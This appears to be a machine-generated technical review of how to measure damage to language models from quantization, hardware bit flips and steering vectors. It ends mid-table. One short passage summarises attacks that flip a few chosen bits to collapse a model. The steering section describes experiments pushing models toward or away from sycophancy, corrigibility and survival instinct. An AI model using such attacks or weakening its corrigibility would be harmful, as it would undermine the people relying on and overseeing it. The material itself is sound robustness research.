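Although rounding isn't random, the formula only assumes that the resulting changes in m look random across many questions. Khan and T provide some support for this assumption. They tested how well a disturbed copy of Qwen3-0.6B could expose the 8-bit copy's wrong answers by disagreeing with them. Copies with Gaussian noise in their weights did about as well as a 4-bit copy with rounding errors of the same average size. But both did poorly, and results varied widely between noise seeds.

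### A reward model that lost 0.03 points

A reward model scores the answers that other models write. Developers use these scores to train models and to choose the best of several answers. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, applied four 4-bit quantization methods to reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The formula fits this task closely because the model scores both answers and prefers the one with the higher score.

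Quantizing a one-billion-weight model based on Llama 3.2 to NF4, a common 4-bit format, lowered its accuracy from 88.41% to 88.38%, a net loss of one correct decision. But 119 decisions (4.0%) changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

Larger models changed far fewer decisions. These are the results for four models of the same family, based on Qwen3, under NF4 and under plain rounding to 4 bits:

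| Model size | Clean accuracy | NF4: accuracy change | NF4: flips | Plain rounding: accuracy change | Plain rounding: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 87.54% | −2.08 | 6.83% | −4.96 | 12.33% |
| 1.7 billion | 92.06% | −0.97 | 3.58% | −3.32 | 6.20% |
| 4 billion | 94.91% | −0.44 | 1.24% | −0.60 | 2.28% |
| 8 billion | 95.08% | −0.20 | 1.21% | −0.74 | 1.61% |

Quantization noise was smaller relative to the margins in the larger models. Under NF4, σ fell from 34% of the standard deviation of m in the smallest model to 10% in the largest. On a wider set of comparisons, the share with a margin below 2σ fell from 24.9% to 7.0%. Shewale and colleagues call this range the vulnerability window, and it contained 89% to 100% of the flips in each reward model they tested.

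A rounding method that reduces output error can still flip more decisions. GPTQ adjusts the rounded weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. In the Llama-based model, it cut the typical output error to about a third of that from plain rounding, in the layers that Shewale and colleagues checked. But it changed 9.18% of the decisions, compared with 7.04% for plain rounding. GPTQ minimizes the average error regardless of which decisions are close.

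### Where the formula fails

To test the formula, Shewale and colleagues estimated σ on half of the pairs and predicted the flip rate on the other half. The prediction was too high for all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method. For the Llama-based model under NF4, the predicted rate was 7.29% and the observed rate was 3.77%.

They leave the gap unexplained. One possible cause is that quantization tends to shrink all the margins in proportion, which raises the measured σ without reversing any decision. But a version of the formula that allowed for shrinking did better in only 17 of the 30 cases, so shrinking can't be the whole explanation.

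The flip rate among 200 sample pairs predicted the rate on the remaining pairs more accurately than the formula did, with an average error of 0.99 percentage points compared with 2.35. The margin was a very good predictor of which decisions would flip. If one flipped and one unflipped pair are picked at random, the flipped one has the smaller margin about 93% of the time. This prediction only requires ranking the pairs by margin, without σ or the bell curve.

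The formula can also predict too few flips. Shewale and colleagues tested three generative judges, which are ordinary chat models that read two responses and name the better one. They used the difference between the output scores of "A" and "B" as the margin. The observed flip rate was higher than predicted in two of six cases. For Qwen2.5-7B under NF4, it was 4.8% against a predicted 4.3%. For Qwen2.5-3B under plain rounding, it was 37.6% against a predicted 23.6%.

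Some of the judges' decisions flipped despite margins of three to five σ, which would almost never happen if quantization errors followed a bell curve. Large errors must therefore be more common than the formula assumes, at least on some comparisons. An engineer who used the formula to guarantee a maximum flip rate for these judges would have been wrong.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Shewale and colleagues also tested the Llama-based reward model on a typical job, choosing the best of several candidate solutions. They gave the original and NF4 versions 1,000 mathematics problems with 64 candidates each. The two versions were only 0.03 points apart on RewardBench, but they chose different candidates for 50.3% of the problems.

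In nearly a third of these cases, at least one version had a tie for the top score. Without those cases, the two versions disagreed on 34.5% of all problems. This is much higher than the 4.0% on RewardBench because the top few of the 64 candidates usually have nearly equal scores, so a small change can alter which one ranks first.

Most of the changed choices still led to the same final answer, since many candidates reach the same answer by different routes. The final answer differed in only 4.5% of cases. The original version's choices were correct 0.8 percentage points more often, but the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to +1.7, so the experiment doesn't show whether quantization reduced accuracy.

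The pattern held for six combinations of model and method: 14.6% to 65.7% of choices changed (ties excluded), as did 2.6% to 9.6% of final answers. The loss in accuracy did not reliably predict how many choices would change. One combination lost 28 times as much RewardBench accuracy as the Llama-based model did under NF4, but only 22.1% of its choices changed.

### When a changed answer matters

A changed decision need not be a worse one. As Shewale and colleagues write, "churn is not damage". If a model was almost undecided between two responses, swapping them may do no harm, and the best-of-64 results fit this view.

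Whether the changes do harm depends on the model, the method and the questions. In another experiment, the reward models had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem over three wrong ones written to be persuasive. Across four models with fewer than 8 billion weights, plain rounding changed 146 choices for the worse and 54 for the better. But in two models from another family, NF4 changed 13 choices for the worse and 41 for the better.

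Dutta and colleagues argue that flips signal harm in longer texts. They had GPT-4 grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. All six quantized versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model scored lower than the original, by 0.21 to 0.63 points on a ten-point scale. The 8-bit GPTQ version lost 0.21 points even though it had flipped almost no answers on MMLU. One version of the 13-billion-weight model gained 0.35 points, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the grading. The same noise could explain the smaller losses.

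Dutta and colleagues also read the models' responses. In one example, a satellite in a circular orbit slows down, and the model has to say how the orbit's size and period change. The original model correctly said that both increase, while the 8-bit and 4-bit versions said that the orbit shrinks. Such examples show that response quality can fall even when accuracy doesn't, but they chose the examples by hand and call this part of their study subjective.

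Accuracy alone is enough when the test closely resembles the model's real work and only the total number of correct answers counts. But if customers have built on the old model's answers, each change can break something, even if the total stays the same. Changed answers also matter when two copies of a model have to agree, such as one on a phone and one on a server. In these cases, the engineer should report gains and losses separately, and can use a test for paired answers to check whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain.

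### Reasoning models on long problems

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, so a small change has many chances to alter the result. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming. It calls quantization lossless if accuracy falls by no more than 1 percentage point. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, the best 8-bit method met this standard on average at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, even though it rounded the activations and the stored results for earlier tokens as well as the weights.

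With 4 bits throughout, the loss depended on how hard the problems were. These are the results of the best 4-bit method for the 32-billion-weight model:

| Test | Clean | 4-bit | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.39% | 94.39% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (mixed difficulty) | 96.40% | 95.00% | 98.5% |
| AIME-120 (hard competition problems) | 61.67% | 57.50% | 93.2% |

Testing only on GSM8K would have shown no loss. The AIME figure is uncertain because it represents a net loss of five problems out of 120, and the models generated tokens partly at random. But Liu and colleagues saw the same trend across the five difficulty levels of MATH-500.

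Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied how quantized reasoning models fail in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. When they rounded the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 3 bits with AWQ, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and the average length of its reasoning rose from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

The team then used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers by cause, after tuning the prompt until GPT-5 agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. The original model made 72 errors on the 500 problems. In 19 of them, it had found the right answer along the way but didn't give it as the final answer. The quantized model made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. If these are added to the correct answers, the original model found the solution to 89% of the problems and the quantized model to 75%. The ability to find a solution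 therefore fell much less than accuracy did, although the quantized model's longer reasoning also gave it more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

Small margins again seem to be part of the cause. When both models continued the same text, the KL divergence between them tended to be higher where the original's next-token prediction was less certain (rank correlation 0.92). Average divergence was highest for tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning, and lowest for mathematical symbols.

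To test this explanation, Lotfi and colleagues applied a penalty that lowered the output scores of 50 such hesitation words. The quantized model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, and its reasoning shrank to 12,900 tokens. With the same treatment, the original model's accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 85.8%. The quantized model therefore kept 71% of the original's accuracy, up from 55%. Both accuracies measured with the penalty are slightly inflated, because the team reports each model at the penalty strength that worked best for it.

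Larger models were affected much less. With the same 3-bit method, a 14-billion-weight model lost an average of 4 percentage points over five benchmarks, and its reasoning became about 14% longer.

When a quantized model rambles, its score also depends on the token limit. *STEPQuant* (2026) rounds a Kimi model's recurrent state, which is its running summary of the text, to 4 bits. The model then wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, with a limit of 65,536, and got almost none right. Most of its attempts must have reached or come close to the limit, so accuracy alone can't show whether the model was unable to solve the problems or unable to stop writing. It helps to report the average length and the share of answers that reach the limit alongside accuracy.

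The MLPerf rules for GPT-OSS 120B include a check of this kind that requires the average output length to stay within 10% of the reference. But MLCommons applies it when the model summarizes health articles with low reasoning effort, so a model whose outputs become needlessly long only on hard problems could still pass.

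## Fault injection: average loss and rare collapse

Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, while a hardware fault usually changes far fewer numbers but can make one of them tens of thousands of times larger. Averaging the loss across faults can hide the few that wreck the model.

### What a flipped bit does to a number

The float16 format, which many language models use, stores a number as 16 bits. Bit 15 is the sign, bits 14 to 10 are the exponent E, and bits 9 to 0 are the mantissa M:

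value = ± 2<sup>E − 15</sup> × (1 + M / 1,024)

The exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa sets a point between that power and the next. For 0.75, E is 14 and M is 512. Flipping a single bit gives these results:

| Flipped bit | Part of the number | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.7505 |
| 9 | Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 |
| 10 | Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| 13 | Second-highest exponent bit | 0.0029 |
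| 14 | Highest exponent bit | 49,152 |
| 15 | Sign | −0.75 |

Bit 14 is worth 16 in the exponent, so switching it on multiplies the number by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. The bit is off in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all weights, so flipping it almost always makes a weight much larger.

### How brief and lasting faults spread

Sun and colleagues traced how computation faults, which affect activations, and memory faults, which affect weights, spread through a model. The error from a computation fault stays with one token until the next attention layer mixes the tokens. Before then, a normalization step, which rescales each vector to a standard size, often shrinks the error. A memory fault causes errors in all tokens at once, and again each time the model generates a new token.

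Memory faults did more harm in their 13 million injections. The average loss over all tasks and fault types was 2.28% of the clean score, and the largest was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B solving GSM8K word problems with a damaged weight. They flipped two bits per weight because error-correcting codes in modern GPU memory repair single flips.

### One flip per answer on 13 tasks

Huang and colleagues built a fault injector called LLMFI that can also control when the fault occurs. It divides the writing of an answer into three stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the prompt and stores intermediate results. In the first-token stage, it processes the last token of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In the decode stage, it produces the remaining tokens.

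The main experiment used three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights: Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek LLM 7B and Gemma 7B. For each trial, LLMFI flipped one random bit in a random part of a random layer, either in an activation or in a weight. The team ran ten trials for every question, at each stage and for each kind of fault. The table gives the resulting losses in percentage points, averaged over the three models:

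| Task | Clean accuracy | Computation fault: prefill | First token | Decode | Memory fault: prefill | First token | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.3% | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | 67.0% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.2% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 77.6% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
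| TruthfulQA | 62.8% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande | 62.8% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MMMLU (multilingual) | 43.6% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| XCOPA (multilingual) | 55.7% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 61.2% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 23.3% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
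| MBPP (programming) | 36.4% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The first nine tasks are multiple choice, and the last four require the model to write a solution. Huang and colleagues report largest losses of 4.25% for multiple choice (on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions) and 5.01% for written solutions (on HumanEval). These figures are percentage points, averaged over three models. Single models lost up to 4.65 points on BoolQ and 5.31 on HumanEval. Average retention is 94.9% on BoolQ but only 88.2% on HumanEval, where the clean score was half as high.

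The multilingual rows are the least reliable because their clean scores are weak, a problem Huang and colleagues warn about. On MMMLU, for example, the two kinds of fault at the first token do almost the same damage, unlike on most other multiple-choice tasks. Additional tests on Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 models of similar size gave results much like the main ones.

### The first token and the last layers

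On a multiple-choice question, the first generated token is usually the answer, so a later fault can't change it. A computation fault at the first-token stage is the most harmful because it disturbs the activations that determine the answer. A fault during prefill affects one of many prompt tokens, most of which matter less.

This suggests checking the first token. Huang and colleagues had the model produce it twice and start again if the two copies differed. The check caught 82.2% of the harmful computation faults in the first two stages and increased the time to the first token by only 3.37%. Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped. With Phi on ARC, accuracy under a first-token fault rose from 78.46% with no examples to 81.76% with ten, while accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable.

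The effect of a fault also depends on which layer it hits. With Phi on ARC, accuracy was between 81.26% and 82.21% when the fault hit any of the first 29 layers, and between 80.16% and 80.39% for the last three, which have few or no layers after them to correct the error. Within the last layer, the most sensitive component was the table that shrinks the feedforward part's long vector back to normal length. Faults there lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Huang and colleagues argue that shrinking a vector concentrates an error and lengthening it spreads the error out. The table's position may matter as much as its shape, since its output goes directly into the residual stream.

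### Memory faults in long answers

When the model has to write a solution, memory faults do more damage than computation faults at every stage in the table. After a computation fault, the model usually continues normally if the fault doesn't change the token, but a damaged weight keeps disturbing later steps. On HumanEval, a fault during prefill lowered the score by 2.3 points if it hit an activation and by 4.2 points if it hit a weight.

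The decode columns probably understate the risk. LLMFI picked a random step up to the maximum length, which is 512 tokens for HumanEval, so many faults must have occurred after a short program was complete. When Huang and colleagues fixed the step, early faults did more harm than late ones. They also took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two. They suggest that such steps produce tokens that the rest of the solution depends on, such as a number in a calculation.

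Faults can also occur in the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values for earlier tokens. These faults did less damage than faults in weights, lowering average ARC accuracy by 0.23 points (DeepSeek) to 0.78 points (Phi). But the loss again varied around the average. Phi's accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9's.

### Bit position and number format

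Computation faults in bit 14 during prefill lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.79%, about what a model would score by always answering "yes". Flips in other positions gave between 80.46% and 92.89%. The highest of these scores is above the clean score of 84.00%, so the figures for single positions must be noisy or come from a different selection of questions.

A random flip hits bit 14 one time in 16. If that flip causes a loss of 21 points and flips of the other 15 bits cause none, the average loss is 1.3 points. The measured loss for random flips at this stage was 1.29 points, so bit 14 may account for nearly all of it.

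Two flips in the same weight are worse than one. Across the 13 tasks, Phi averaged 65.54% in the clean run, 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two. The loss more than doubled, from 1.6 to 3.6 points, though Huang and colleagues describe the second drop as slight.

Both Huang's and Sun's teams found float16 more robust than float32, and bfloat16 the most fragile. Bfloat16 has 16 bits, like float16, but it uses eight of them for the exponent, so flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Quantized integers were the most robust. If an 8-bit format with a step of 0.01 stores 0.75 as 75, flipping one bit changes the value by at most 1.28. Under two-bit memory faults, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly 100% of their fault-free accuracy.

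The two teams got opposite results for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward parts, called experts. On ARC, a memory fault during prefill lowered the score of Microsoft's 42-billion-weight mixture-of-experts Phi model by 0.7 points and that of the ordinary Phi by 1.4. Huang and colleagues explain that many faults land in experts the model isn't using. Sun and colleagues tested a different mixture-of-experts model and found it slightly less robust than its ordinary counterpart on multiple-choice questions, because a fault can spread and change which experts the router picks later. Each team compared only one pair of models, so neither result establishes a general rule.

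### From loss per fault to expected loss

To turn these losses per fault into an expected loss, an operator needs the fault rate:

expected loss = chance of a fault during one answer × average loss when a fault occurs

According to the online notes *Silent data corruption*, Meta reported six silent corruptions while training a model on 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, or one per 144,000 GPU-days. At that rate, an answer that occupies one GPU for ten seconds has about a one in 1.2 billion chance of a fault. If each fault lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, faults cause about one extra wrong answer in 25 billion.

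That estimate is probably too low, because it counts only the corruptions that someone noticed and because faults cluster in defective chips. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, a much higher rate than for cosmic-ray errors. If a company spread its work evenly and a defective device corrupted every answer it produced, the faults would make one answer in 20,000 wrong. The true figure must be lower, since these faults appear only with certain data, voltages and temperatures. Still, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, so the fault rate matters far more than whether a fault lowers the score by 4 points or 5.

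Whether protection is worthwhile also depends on the fault rate. Huang and colleagues ran Phi's most sensitive feedforward table in 8-bit integers. On ARC, this raised accuracy under a first-token fault from 81.76% to 83.01% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%. Retention improved from 96.0% to 98.4%. Yet the change raises overall accuracy only if more than 39% of answers contain such a fault, a rate no data centre operator would tolerate.

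Real faults may also differ from a single random flip. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. About half of the 600 million corrupted values were zero. Where bits had flipped, fewer than 40% of cases involved a single bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. A defect in the control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the chip's processors. For permanent defects like these, random single flips overstate the share of exponent errors and understate how many values are corrupted together.

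Similar defects can disrupt training. In *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), models withstood rare faults in 7,664 training runs, but even moderate rates of faults in certain circuits and number formats could make training fail.

### Collapse in a few seeds out of hundreds

LLMFI draws a new fault for every trial and records whether one answer was right, which suits brief faults. But a damaged weight can stay in place for thousands of answers, and an average over faults doesn't show whether some of them ruin every answer. To find out, a researcher has to keep each set of bit flips in place for a whole test.

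Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, injected random bit flips into OPT-125M, a small language model, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. They ran 500 random seeds, flipping each bit in the main weight tables with probability 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, or about 200,000 flips per seed. They measured perplexity on ordinary text and counted anything above 100 as a collapse. Most seeds stayed close to normal, but 26 of the 500 (5.2%) collapsed, and the worst reached a perplexity of 6,442.

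Liu and Chen replayed the flips from some of the collapsed runs one at a time and found some that could cause a collapse on their own. In the cases they traced, the damaged weight multiplied an activation about 30 times as large as its neighbours, which enlarged the error by the same factor. So the number of flips matters less than whether one of them lands in a critical place.

The scan shows that a model can be close to normal under nearly every random pattern of damage and useless under a few. This doesn't contradict the small losses in the LLMFI study, which used far fewer flips, a different number format and accuracy instead of perplexity.

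### How many seeds a test needs

If a share p of seeds leads to collapse, the chance that n seeds contain none is:

chance of missing every collapse = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For OPT-125M, a researcher who used ten seeds would have a 59% chance (0.948<sup>10</sup>) of seeing no collapses and reporting that the model is stable. They would need 57 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

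Liu and Chen also ran 1,000 seeds on each of four larger models at the same flip probability. The last two columns apply the formula to their collapse rates:

| Model | Collapse rate | Worst perplexity | Chance that ten seeds miss every collapse | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 5.2% | 6,442 | 59% | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 32,500 | 71% | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2% | 226 | 98% | 1,497 |
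| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.1% | 153 | 99% | 2,995 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 934 | 99% | 2,995 |

Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B received almost the same number of flips, about 15.6 million per seed, but Qwen collapsed 34 times as often. The three lowest collapse rates are rough estimates because each is based on only one or two collapses. Even the rate for OPT-125M could plausibly be from 3.6% to 7.5%, and at 3.6% a researcher would need over 80 seeds.

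Seeing no collapses with a defence is weak evidence that it works if collapses are rare without it. Liu and Chen propose a defence that spreads large activations over many numbers, and none of the four larger models collapsed in 1,000 seeds with it. This result is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B, which collapsed 34 times without the defence. Llama 2 7B collapsed only once without it, and an unprotected model that collapses on average once per 1,000 seeds would show no collapse in 37% of such tests. Liu and Chen caution that there may still be some risk when no failures are observed.

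The random seed can affect accuracy even when no model collapses. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight models by adding noise and by removing random weights, neurons or layers. The median difference in accuracy between two seeds was 11.7 points on the same task with damage of the same strength.

### Scores for rare failures

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a four-option test correctly, and a researcher runs the whole test under each of 1,000 random faults. In model A, 52 faults reduce accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing, and the rest have no effect. In model B, every fault reduces accuracy to 77.1%. Assume that no fault turns a wrong answer into a right one.

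| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 1st percentile of accuracy | 25% | 77.1% |
| Collapse rate (accuracy below 40%) | 5.2% | 0% |
| Right answers that become wrong | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| The same, if software catches every collapse | 0% | 3.6% |

The mean doesn't distinguish the two models. It suits an operator who spreads work over many machines and cares only about the total number of errors. A mean of perplexities has the opposite weakness, since perplexity has no upper limit and a single seed can raise the mean sharply. The worst OPT-125M seed alone adds about 13 to the average over 500 seeds.

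A low percentile shows how severe the bad cases are, but it needs many trials and can change sharply when only a few results differ. If 48 faults instead of 52 caused a collapse in model A, the 5th percentile would rise from 25% to 80%. The collapse rate is steadier and easier to explain, provided the researcher sets the threshold before the test. The collapse rate suits anyone who runs one copy of a model for a long time, since a single bad fault could ruin all of that copy's work.

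The rate of silent wrong answers matters most when nobody checks the output. Broken text is easy to notice, and restarting the model restores the damaged weight, but a wrong number in a fluent solution may go unnoticed. Sun and colleagues found that most wrong answers on GSM8K were fluent, except with Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults.

Crashes are a separate outcome, and tests that only change weights and activations rarely produce them. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the values that individual GPU instructions use, including memory addresses. A single flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip acted independently, eight would do so in 85.9% of runs, so the flips barely seem to interact. Except for flips in the highest bits, crashes were more than ten times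 as common as changed text.

Studies define silent errors differently, so their rates are hard to compare. Chai's team counts any change in the generated tokens, even if the answer stays correct, while Sun's team counts a final answer that doesn't match the reference. Readers can tell model A from model B if a report gives the mean, the collapse rate, and how many right answers became wrong without a crash or a warning.

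### Deliberately chosen flips

All these scores measure the effect of random faults, but an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do far more damage with far fewer flips. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, review attacks in which a handful of flips among billions of weights destroyed a model's accuracy. In Liu and Chen's tests, a few chosen flips made every unprotected model collapse, while most of the random patterns of hundreds of thousands or millions of flips left perplexity near normal. High retention under random faults is therefore no evidence that a model would withstand an attack, however many seeds the researcher has run.

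## Steering: how much loss of ability to allow

Engineers add a steering vector to change a model's behaviour, so a steering test needs to measure the intended change as well as any loss of ability. If it measured only the loss, a vector that does nothing would get a perfect score. Tests of rounding errors and flipped bits only need to measure the harm, because those errors have no intended benefit.

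### Harmless because it does nothing

Published methods can fail in exactly this way. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of working a given concept into a model's answers. A grader model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared, how relevant the answer was to the question, and how fluent it was. These are average changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-9B on English questions:

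| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUSteer | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Random direction (a control) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Prompt Steering | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Of the six methods, DiffMean is an ordinary steering vector, AUSteer changes a few selected components of the activations, ReFT-r1 and A-PSR learn their interventions through training, and Prompt Steering just puts an instruction in front of the question. The sixth is a random direction. Judged by the two losses alone, AUSteer would rank first and the random direction second, but neither brought the concept into the answers. Ranking by the concept alone would also be misleading, because it would put ReFT-r1 ahead of Prompt Steering even though ReFT-r1 lost nearly half of the relevance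 scale.

### From a budget to a steering strength

One way to use both scores is to limit the loss of capability and maximize the change in behaviour. Raj plots a behaviour–capability frontier, which shows the largest change in behaviour available for each allowed loss of capability. The study steers four models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct) towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy (flattering agreement), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

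The procedure has six steps:

1. Build the direction. For each behaviour, compute a steering vector at every layer from 204 to 900 pairs of opposed answers. Rescale the seven behaviours' vectors at each layer to the same length, so that a coefficient of 1 is an equally long push for all of them.
2. Choose the layer. On new questions, measure how much probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour. Scan every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1, then try nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. Keep the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.
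3. Set the capability budget at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
4. Choose the coefficient. Measure the change in accuracy on about 1,500 questions each from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (the harder ARC science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues). Among the coefficients that fit the budget on all three, take the one with the largest change in behaviour.
5. Freeze the vector, the layer and the coefficient.
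6. Test the frozen setting on behaviour and capability questions that played no part in the choice. If it fails, record the failure and don't choose again.

What has to fit the budget in step 4 is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. To calculate it, Raj redraws the questions at random 10,000 times, always keeping a question's steered and unsteered results together. If L<sub>k</sub>(α) is the lower end for benchmark k at coefficient α, and ε is the budget, the rule is:

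C(α) = the smallest of L<sub>MMLU</sub>(α), L<sub>ARC</sub>(α) and L<sub>HellaSwag</sub>(α)

α is allowed if C(α) ≥ −ε

Suppose a sycophancy vector gives the following results, all in percentage points:

| Coefficient | Gain in sycophancy | Lower end, MMLU | Lower end, ARC-Challenge | Lower end, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 9 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 14 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −4.6 |
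| 2 | 17 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −9.3 |

A budget of 1 point allows a coefficient of 0.5, a budget of 3 allows 1, and a budget of 5 allows 1.5. Without HellaSwag, a coefficient of 1.5 would also have fit the 3-point budget. In the real experiments, the benchmark that set the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three models.

A coefficient of zero is always allowed, so the procedure can end with no steering. It chooses the layer without regard to capability, so it would miss a layer that gave nearly the same change in behaviour with a smaller loss of capability.

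### How many choices held up

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 choices at each budget. A choice survives if, on the new questions, the behaviour has clearly moved the intended way and the losses on all three benchmarks are still within the budget.

| | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering chosen | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering chosen | 24 | 55 | 56 |
| Survived on new questions | 9 | 40 | 43 |
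| Survivors among steered choices | 37.5% | 72.7% | 76.8% |
| Survivors among all 56 | 16.1% | 71.4% | 76.8% |

Raj reports the fourth row. The last row is more useful to someone who wants a particular behaviour from a particular model, because it also counts the cases where the budget allowed no steering.

The changes in behaviour mostly held up on new questions. Averaged over all 109 distinct settings, the probability of the desired answer rose by 12.5 points on the questions used to choose the settings and by 12.4 on the new ones. When the allowed loss of ability was 1 point, 23 of the 24 steered settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only nine stayed within that limit.

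Some of those failures may not be real losses of ability. Suppose steering flips 4% of the answers on a benchmark, with equal gains and losses, so that the true loss is zero. On 1,500 questions, the interval then extends this far to either side of the measured change:

1.96 × √(0.04 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 point

The harmless vector in this example passes a 1-point test only if its measured change is zero or better, which has about an even chance of happening. If the three benchmarks behave independently, it passes all of them about one time in eight. With a 3-point budget, it would almost always pass. This could explain much of the jump in survival between the two budgets, and Raj also warns that the 1-point results may partly reflect conservative confidence bounds. A budget as tight as 1 point requires more questions. With 6,000, the margin in this example would fall from one point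 to half a point.

That doesn't explain why about a quarter of the steered settings still failed at 3 and 5 points. The selection rule is probably part of the reason. It picks the most effective coefficient that passes, which tends to lie close to the limit. That coefficient's result may also be partly luck, as with the best of many random seeds. A researcher could leave a safety margin by selecting with a 2-point limit and confirming with a 3-point limit.

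Raising the allowed loss from 3 to 5 points added only three survivors. A higher limit can also permit stronger steering towards a behaviour that already had a usable vector, but counting survivors doesn't measure that benefit.

### Matched control directions

A confirmed change in behaviour might still be unrelated to what the vector is supposed to represent. For example, adding any large vector could make a model agree more often. Raj therefore compared each of the 109 frozen settings with three kinds of control vector, using 20 of each kind.

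A norm-matched control has the same length as the steering vector but points in a random direction. If the control had the same effect, the vector's length would be enough to explain the result.

To make a label-shuffled control, the software repeats the whole extraction on the same examples but swaps the two answers in each pair with probability one half, then rescales the resulting direction to the length of the original. This tests whether any direction from these examples would work, even without consistent information about which answer shows the behaviour.

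The third control is a random vector scaled to disrupt the model's output as much as the steering vector does. Vectors of equal length can disrupt the output by very different amounts, so the software scales the random vector until its effect on the next-token probabilities matches the steering vector's to within 10% in KL divergence, measured on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. If general disruption caused the effect, this control should reproduce it.

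| Vector | Average gain in the intended direction | Settings where steering beat nearly all 20 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.124 | |
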